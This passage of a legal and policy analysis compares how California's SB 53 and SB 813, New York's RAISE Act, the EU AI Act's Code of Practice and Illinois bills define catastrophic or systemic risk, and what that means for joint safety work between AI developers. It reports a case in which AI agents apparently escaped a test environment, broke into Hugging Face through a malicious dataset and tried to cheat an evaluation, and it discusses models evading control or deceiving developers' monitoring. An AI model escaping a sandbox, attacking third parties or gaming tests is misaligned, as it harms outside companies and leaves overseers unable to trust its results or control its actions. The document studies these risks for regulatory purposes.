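The deception category is the only one that might apply, because it does not require physical harm. Exploiting a software flaw to escape is not necessarily deceptive. The agents also communicated through message boards without human involvement, but that would count as deception only if they concealed their activity from OpenAI, through the boards or otherwise. Hugging Face described a "malicious dataset" used to break into its software and run code. That may have deceived Hugging Face's systems, but the definition requires deception of the model's developer.

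The agents' apparent attempt to cheat is better evidence, since a false test result would mislead OpenAI about what its models could do. A lawyer would still have to show that the evaluation was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The category also excludes behavior in a test designed to elicit that kind of deception. This exclusion probably would not help OpenAI, because a cybersecurity test is meant to elicit hacking skills rather than deception, and the plan did not include an attack on an outside company. An unsupervised attack on this scale could also indicate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

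At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a similar report from Politico. LawAI, a legal research organization, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws. Snow's view does not bind a court, but it is well supported for the three categories that require harm. Whether the attack met the deception category depends on detailed evidence about the agents' conduct.

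The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and it covered deception even if the deception did not show an increased catastrophic risk. The Legislature narrowed several categories to incidents that result in actual harm, and for loss of control it kept only death and bodily injury. As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable on its own. After the attack, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen the law.

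These differences matter for information sharing between rivals. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, as The Next Web reported, so the companies may have had weaknesses in common. They would not have learned of each other's problems through SB 53. The state can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the Act does not provide for sending them to other developers. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, but the summary will arrive too late, and probably contain too little detail, to help developers fix a specific weakness.

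"Critical safety incident" would therefore be a poor limit for such an exchange, because companies could share information about an escape that had injured someone, but often not about a near miss. "Catastrophic risk" fits better because companies would not have to wait for the damage to happen. A project to stop agents from escaping test environments concerns both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, and the companies could argue that a similar escape might foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage.

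### The yearly review and SB 813

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the department could recommend replacing the computing threshold with a test of a model's capabilities.

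The Department cannot change the law itself. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update some definitions by regulation, but the final Act leaves changes to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. As of August, the state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

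The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The Legislature could still amend the casualty threshold or add human-directed cyberattacks, but the Department has no duty to recommend either change. If a contract or exemption borrowed SB 53's definitions, the companies and models it covered might therefore change after a yearly review, while the harms they could work on together stayed the same. The contract or exemption would need to specify whether it used the 2025 text or included later amendments.

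A federal law could in turn affect the review, because the Department's recommendations must align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress defined "frontier model" for an antitrust exemption, California might adopt the same definition for its safety duties. Lawmakers would then have to consider that a broad definition could let more companies cooperate but also impose reporting duties on more of them.

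California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, instead creates a system for the state to designate independent verification organizations, which are auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire them. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not use "catastrophic risk" or "frontier model" in its operative sections. It refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and leaves the criteria for choosing the auditors to the state's Government Operations Agency. An earlier version listed cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful persuasion, and model autonomy, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the Legislature removed the list.

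SB 813 provides more directly for contact between competitors than SB 53 does. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the procedures and criteria for auditors, and these groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". The groups resemble the forums in the April 2024 version of SB 1047, but their subject is auditing, and the law does not limit their discussions to a defined kind of catastrophe. Engineers could therefore discuss how an auditor should test for a dangerous capability without first showing that the capability might kill more than 50 people. SB 813 gives them no antitrust exemption, so an agreement to delay their models would carry the same legal risk as one made elsewhere.

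## The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a draft, and based it on the main terms of SB 1047. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the entire article with one modelled on SB 53. The two versions are quite different but have the same name and the same place in New York's General Business Law, so "the RAISE Act" can mean either one.

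### Critical harm in the first version

The first version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces in full, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

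- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through an AI model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it, provided that the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence

This list was shorter than SB 1047's, with no separate category for cyberattacks and no catch-all for comparable harms. Without those categories, it would not have covered the malware attack on a power grid, because people directed that attack.

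In other respects the definition was broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so if ten groups used the same model to make nerve agents and each killed 12 people, the 120 deaths could count together. It was not limited to a few named crimes. It had no exclusion for public information, although a developer could argue that a model only repeating a public recipe does not "materially enable" anything.

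The first version also covered some smaller models. A frontier model normally had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. But a model distilled from one, meaning trained to copy its abilities, also counted if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The Act's duties applied only to large developers, which had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million to copy a rival's frontier model would therefore have had no duties, so the distillation rule mattered mainly for the cheaper versions that large developers make of their own models. If used to set the limits of joint safety work, the rule would have allowed rivals to study together whether dangerous abilities survive distillation.

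### Harm through another person's act

Most weapons cases involve a person who misuses the model. Under the first version, harm inflicted by such an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of the developer's activities only if three conditions all held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities
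- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

In the nerve agent example, foreseeability would probably be the hardest condition to show. Hardly anyone who uses a public chatbot wants to make a nerve agent, and a developer could argue that an attack was possible but not probable. The best evidence that the developer could have prevented the attack might be that a rival's model refused the same questions.

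The prevention condition makes sense for a duty, since it would be unfair to blame a developer for harm it could not have avoided. It would have had an odd effect as a limit on joint work. If nobody yet knew how to stop a kind of misuse, the resulting harm might not count as critical harm, and rivals working together to invent the first safeguard would then fall outside the definition. Once they succeeded, the same harm could count, and each of them might have to adopt the safeguard before releasing a model.

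### The protocol and the ban on dangerous releases

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if carried out successfully, including security against sophisticated attackers. It also had to explain in detail how the developer tested for unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover, for example, whether the model could evade control or be used to create another frontier model.

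The developer had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It did not have to publish the records, but if two developers had chosen to compare results, each would already have had a usable description of its methods.

The first version also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. Because the ban applied to every large developer, it could have kept a dangerous model off the market without any agreement between rivals. But the Act did not specify what made a risk unreasonable, so developers would have had a reason to discuss the question. Comparing which test results worried them would have carried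 little legal risk, but jointly deciding which models to hold back would have been close to a pacing agreement.

### What the amendment changed

When Hochul signed the first version, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first article and adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

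| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Separate attacks | Could count together | Harm must arise from a single incident |
| Autonomous conduct | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
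| Loss of control | Only if the model's conduct met another part of the definition | A separate route |
| Harm through another person | Three conditions | No separate test |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost exceeded $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |

Some of the changes narrow the law, but others broaden it. A nerve agent attack that kills 60 people could qualify only under the amended version. The amended version also makes the attack easier to connect to the developer, whose activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm. Both versions preserve a large developer's defence that somebody else was responsible.

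The amendment removed the RAISE Act's strongest restriction, the ban on deployment, and replaced the safety and security protocol with California's frontier AI framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is fair for the duties to disclose. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a DWT lawyer, sees many conceptual similarities between the protocol and the framework and thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. However, the protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk, while the framework gives the developer more freedom to decide how much protection to promise.

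The amendment narrowed the reporting requirement for near misses. The first version covered incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or someone stole its weights, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The amended version uses SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, and only the deception category could apply to the attack.

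The amendment also made one kind of joint testing harder. Under the first version, a developer could let others use its model to evaluate "other frontier models" without this counting as deployment. The amended exclusion covers access mainly for developing or evaluating the model itself. Suppose Anthropic lends OpenAI an unreleased model that is good at finding jailbreaks, so that OpenAI can test its own models with it. On a literal reading, Anthropic has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report.

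### Joint ventures and groups as developers

Both versions of the RAISE Act define a "person" to include a joint venture, an association, a committee and any "group of persons acting in concert". If OpenAI and Anthropic set up a joint venture to train a large model for safety research, the venture may therefore be a frontier developer under the amended version. If they worked together without forming a separate company, they might still count jointly as a frontier developer, because they could be a group acting in concert.

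Most joint safety work would not have this effect, since companies that exchange jailbreaks or test existing models do not train anything. Fine-tuning is less clear. The computing threshold includes the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". A venture that fine-tunes an outside company's model with modest computing power therefore probably falls outside the definition. But if the company that trained the original model belongs to the group, the state could argue that the group also used the computing power from the original training run.

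The heavier duties depend on a $500 million revenue test that includes the revenue of affiliates, such as a company that controls the developer. A research venture under OpenAI's control would therefore be a large frontier developer from the start, even if it sold nothing. The Act does not define "control", so it is uncertain whether either parent in an equal partnership would have it. If neither did, the venture would have to report critical safety incidents, and publish a transparency report if it deployed the model, but it would not need a framework. It would also not face the Attorney General's civil penalties, which apply to failures by large frontier developers.

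A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so large companies could not easily keep such a venture secret.

The companies in the venture must still comply with antitrust law, because both versions of the Act make its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The same is true under SB 53.

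### Detail, deadlines and rules

The framework requirements in the two states differ slightly in wording, though Morrison Foerster calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. If New York enforces the difference, developers will learn more from each other's published frameworks and have less need to exchange information privately.

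New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Anthropic's engineers discovered during a joint test that an OpenAI model had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, and the other parts of the definition applied, OpenAI would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough from them. Anthropic would have no duty to report an incident involving another developer's model. A testing agreement would need to specify whom the testers should tell and how quickly. OpenAI could not wait for the final test report before deciding whether to notify the state.

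A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. DWT contrasts this broad power with California's law, which gives the responsible agency no similar power. The New York office could, for example, try to clarify what counts as a "single incident", which could give the same definition different meanings in the two states.

The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". This phrase could mean either that developers must share their plans and protocols or that they must disclose their plans for sharing information. The text does not clearly let the office order a confidential exchange between competitors, and it provides for passing incident reports only to other government bodies.

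### An agreement drafted in January 2026

Suppose two developers signed an agreement in January 2026 limiting their joint testing to "critical harm" as defined in section 1420(7) of New York's General Business Law. By April they would have needed to rewrite it, because section 1420(7) will define "frontier AI framework" instead when the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. They would have to choose another definition and check each project against it. A study of small distilled models might no longer fit, but research on models that evade control would be easier to include.

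Copying the full definition into the contract would have avoided the broken reference. But the main benefit of borrowing the definition would still have been lost, because New York had abandoned the term.

The companies would have had some warning. Hochul's approval in December was conditional on the agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *new york joins california regulating development frontier ai models*. Legislators introduced the amending bill on January 6, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a careful lawyer could have read the new definition that month. But knowing that changes were coming was not enough to predict them all. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's analysis of the expected final version, correctly anticipated the revenue threshold and the new office but still described "critical harm" and safety and security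 protocols.

The Act's starting date was uncertain. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that the signed Act would take effect on March 19, 2026, but Hochul did not sign the postponement until March 27. The first version therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

An agreement that used SB 53's definition would have needed no changes during those months. New York's adoption of the same wording may make the definition more stable, because a state that departs from it would now create extra work for developers covered by both laws. Federal policy is a separate risk. DWT notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court struck down both laws, companies could keep the wording in their contracts, but state regulators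 would no longer apply it.

### Guidance before January 2027

New York's guidance so far concerns procedure. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the Act, announced its first full-time hire in September 2026. A registration portal for large frontier developers opened in November. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the guidance tells these developers to register by January 1, 2027, and to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These instructions do not explain how the state will interpret "catastrophic risk" or when a group acts "in concert".

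The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. If several developers gave the centre access to their models, it could look for weaknesses the models share without the companies having to show each other unreleased products.

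Lawmakers have proposed another revision, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that it would also extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The law could then cover a joint research venture that had no revenue but spent very heavily on computing, even if neither parent company controlled it.

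## The EU AI Act: systemic risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates AI products according to their use, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, and its strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk". This term covers many more kinds of harm than "critical harm" or "catastrophic risk", and its limits are less clear. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 names the risks that developers must always examine. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it also encourages developers to share safety methods.

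### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The risk that a model guides an amateur through making a nerve agent meets this requirement if only the most advanced models can do so. The risk of spam does not, because small models write spam just as well.

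The risks that meet this standard change as models improve. Suppose that in two years cheap models can find software flaws that only the best models can find today. More people could then attack hospitals and power grids, but on a literal reading the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. If developers had limited a joint project to systemic risk, work on these attacks might no longer qualify, even though it had become more urgent.

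The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's wording is awkward, and a reader could take the negative effects as an alternative to the market impact. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats the market impact as essential in every case, so a danger that could only affect Texas would not count.

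The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a "significant" impact, and the harm does not have to come from one incident. A nerve agent attack that could kill at most 40 people, too few for SB 53's casualty threshold, could therefore be a systemic risk. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so a small chance of an enormous harm can qualify.

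Finally, the impact must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them. If a model has a weakness, every hospital, bank and school that uses one of these products may share it. This requirement fits a single weapon less well, because one group can use a model once to make a nerve agent without anything spreading between companies. One answer is that the dangerous ability itself spreads, since each product built on the model may offer it to more people.

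Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties. The US definitions leave out most of these examples. If a political party used a model to deceive millions of voters in private conversations, without causing deaths or property damage, the deception could easily be a systemic risk but could not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The malware attack on a power grid also qualifies more easily than in California, because the EU definition does not depend on whether a person directed the attack or whether similar code was already public.

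### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so developers have duties for some models in Europe but not in California or New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

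With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for instance, that training went badly and the model performs far below the best ones. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

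- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in tests of capability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

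The Commission can change the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. In California, a state department can only recommend a new threshold to the Legislature. The Commission's power covers the threshold and the benchmarks but not the definition of systemic risk. If a joint venture borrowed the Act's terms, the models it was allowed to study could change while the harms stayed the same, as under SB 53.

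### The four duties

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

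The first duty depends on some joint work, since a single company cannot standardise a test alone. European standards bodies will write formal standards, but these take three years or more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Until then, developers can show that they comply by following the Code or by other adequate means. Article 56 lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers to help draw up such codes. Thirteen independent experts wrote this Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

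The Code's reporting rules cover more than SB 53's critical safety incidents. A developer has ten days to report even a single death that its model led to directly or indirectly. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. By that description, the agents' attack on Hugging Face was a serious incident. OpenAI committed to reporting incidents throughout a model's life cycle when it signed the Code, although it is less clear that the Act itself applies to a model that a company is only testing.

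### Four specified risks and a search for others

The Code's Safety and Security chapter narrows the definition by naming four "specified systemic risks". A developer that signs the Code must assess all four for every model with systemic risk.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
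- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The first three risks resemble the routes in SB 53 but are worded more loosely. The weapons category includes accidents. The cyber category covers help for human attackers, so rivals that warned each other about criminals using their models to write malware would be addressing a specified risk. Loss of control does not require a later death or a billion dollars of damage. Manipulation has no counterpart in the Californian and New York definitions.

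Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, public mental health and the welfare of animals, as well as concentration of power. Developers must consider what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They then check whether each possible risk meets the three essential parts of the definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread along the value chain. Other features, such as harm that would be quick or hard to reverse, count in favour of including a risk. The Code also lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies, such as colluding with other AI models.

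A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves could pose a systemic risk, because public mental health is on the list of examples and a popular chatbot can affect many people. The developer would also have to ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. It probably is not if a small, old chatbot does the same thing, but it may be if the danger comes from a new model's ability to build trust over months of conversation. Two developers could reach different answers about similar products, so a joint project on the problem might meet the definition for one partner but not the other.

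### The framework and "similarly safe" models

Developers that sign must write a Safety and Security Framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For each specified risk, the framework must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards for each tier and explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable.

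The developer also commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. The Code largely lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the developer must justify them and include a safety margin. The AI Office can read the justification. One document could probably serve for both the Code and SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

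The Code reduces some of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
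- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

If the new model qualifies, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk. This makes sense for a small update, since repeating every test would add little. The rule for older models is weaker, because a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment.

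A developer may use a rival's model as the reference, but it must know enough about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's weights. Anthropic, for example, would be very unlikely to give Mistral the weights of Claude. Models with freely downloadable weights are more realistic references, but the developer would still need often unpublished information about them. Like the comparison of protocols in SB 1047, the rule gives developers a reason to learn about each other's models, although most will find it easier to use an older model of their own.

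### What the Code says about working with rivals

Under the Code's "Principle of Cooperation", signatories recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure". They also recognise the importance of working with the AI Office to foster collaboration between researchers, regulators and developers of models with systemic risk. If OpenAI and Google built a shared test environment for cyberattacks, they could cite this text to show that the project had a recognised safety purpose.

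The principle is in the Code's recitals, so it does not require anyone to share information. It refers to agreements to exchange information relevant to systemic risk, which must protect sensitive information and comply with "applicable Union law". That includes competition law, which the Safety and Security chapter never mentions by name. The chapter therefore does not address whether two developers may compare test results before release, or whether their agreement would qualify for an exception under Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

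Under the Code, each developer must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". An aggregate forecast, such as a median date for the whole industry, can help companies prepare safeguards in time. But if only three companies took part, each might be able to work out roughly when the others planned to finish their next models. An independent body could collect the estimates and publish only a wide range of dates, though the Code does not require this.

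A rival might serve as an outside evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to be free from its control, but it does not expressly exclude competitors. OpenAI could argue that it is independent of Anthropic. Amazon would have a harder case because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. An evaluator must also have relevant expertise, secure systems and, if it needs confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, giving evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That access allows better tests than a public chatbot would, but it also shows a competitor much more of the product.

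Developers can get some of the benefit without contacting each other. They report serious incidents to the AI Office, and when they look for new risks, they must consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them. If one company reported that its agents had escaped a test environment, the AI Office could warn the others about the method, as far as its duty of confidentiality allowed. The Code does not require the AI Office to send such warnings, and SB 53 does not provide for them.

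Developers also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments. Having an official chair the meetings makes it less likely that developers will discuss prices or release dates, but they remain subject to competition law, which another part of the Commission enforces.

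### Signatories, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies and organizations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had said in July 2025 that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta has therefore made the same safety commitments in Europe.

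Meta still has to obey Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. For companies that signed the Code, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus enforcement on whether they follow it, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. According to its *General FAQ*, signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. An agreement between rivals that borrowed the Code's list of specified risks would therefore need to name the July 2025 version.

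The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for newer models since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers are only about two months old, companies still rely mainly on the Act and the Code to interpret "systemic risk."

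The main amendments of 2026 did not change the definitions or the other provisions in Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 and 55 and Annex XIII. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but that category concerns uses such as hiring. It also replaced Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. According to its recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. A developer that followed the Code exactly could therefore still be found to have broken the Act, and the Code's encouragement to share methods would be an even weaker defence in a competition case.

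### Too vague or too narrow?

Developers can fairly complain that the Act exposes them to large fines without defining a "significant" impact or how far a harm must spread. One reply is that a numerical threshold would not help much, since the scale of a harm is as hard to predict from tests here as it was under SB 1047. Another is that the Code fills the gap with named risks and measurable capability tiers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is less useful to a company that has not signed it, which can use it for guidance but does not get the enforcement focus promised to signatories.

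Other critics say the Code leaves out too much. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that a draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final Code does require signatories to consider these risks when they look for risks beyond those it specifies. It specifies manipulation of voters but not mass discrimination, so a developer can examine mass discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk. The developer must explain its process to the AI Office, which makes it harder to skip this examination.

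The narrower list is easier to defend because other laws cover some of the missing harms. EU data protection and equality laws apply to models of any size, and from December 2026 the Omnibus will ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The drafters also faced incompatible demands. The European Parliament's research service notes that developers, businesses and civil society groups preferred different solutions (EPRS, 2025), and Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that companies have attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome. A longer list would have made the Code harder for companies to sign, though it is impossible to say how many would have refused.

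If the law let rivals cooperate against any systemic risk, as Article 3(65) defines it, the permission would be even looser than one based on SB 1047's category of comparable harms. The Code's examples of possible systemic risks include risks to "economic security", so rivals might agree to delay a model that could replace accountants and say that they were protecting society from job losses. Accountants might welcome the delay, but customers would wait longer for a cheaper service, and the companies would have more time to sell their old services.

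Limiting joint safety work to the four specified risks would be stricter, but manipulation, one of the four, would still be a problem because developers disagree about what a model should refuse to argue for. If OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed on which kinds of political persuasion their models would refuse to produce, they could present the agreement as work on a specified risk. A campaign that thought the rule unfair would then have fewer competing products to turn to.

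## Illinois and the federal FRONTIER bill

In 2026, lawmakers in Illinois and in Congress wrote bills based on "catastrophic risk" or the older term "critical harm". Some of these bills impose duties like those in SB 53. Others use a threshold of mass harm to protect companies from lawsuits or to limit when the government may stop a model. These protections are the closest precedents for an antitrust exemption, which would also use a definition of harm to determine which conduct is protected.

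### Illinois: SB 315 and two rival bills

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It became law in July. SB 315 requires audits, a requirement that California's Legislature removed from SB 53 and New York has so far only proposed. An auditor that works for several developers may notice a weakness their models share, although confidentiality terms would normally keep it from telling the other developers.

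A month before SB 315 passed, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in the Illinois legislature (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and set up reporting of "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including through self-harm. This liability rule was separate, so harm to one child would not have had to qualify as a catastrophic risk to be covered.

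OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable for "critical harm" unless it caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". The protection would apply if the developer's model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the model had "materially enabled". The bill required developers to publish a safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

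Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model that helps a group make a nerve agent. With SB 3444 in force, the victims' families could sue under ordinary law if the attack killed 90 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 110. A high threshold makes sense for imposing a duty, because the state has the most reason to intervene in the largest disasters, but SB 3444 would have used the same threshold to excuse developers from paying for those disasters.

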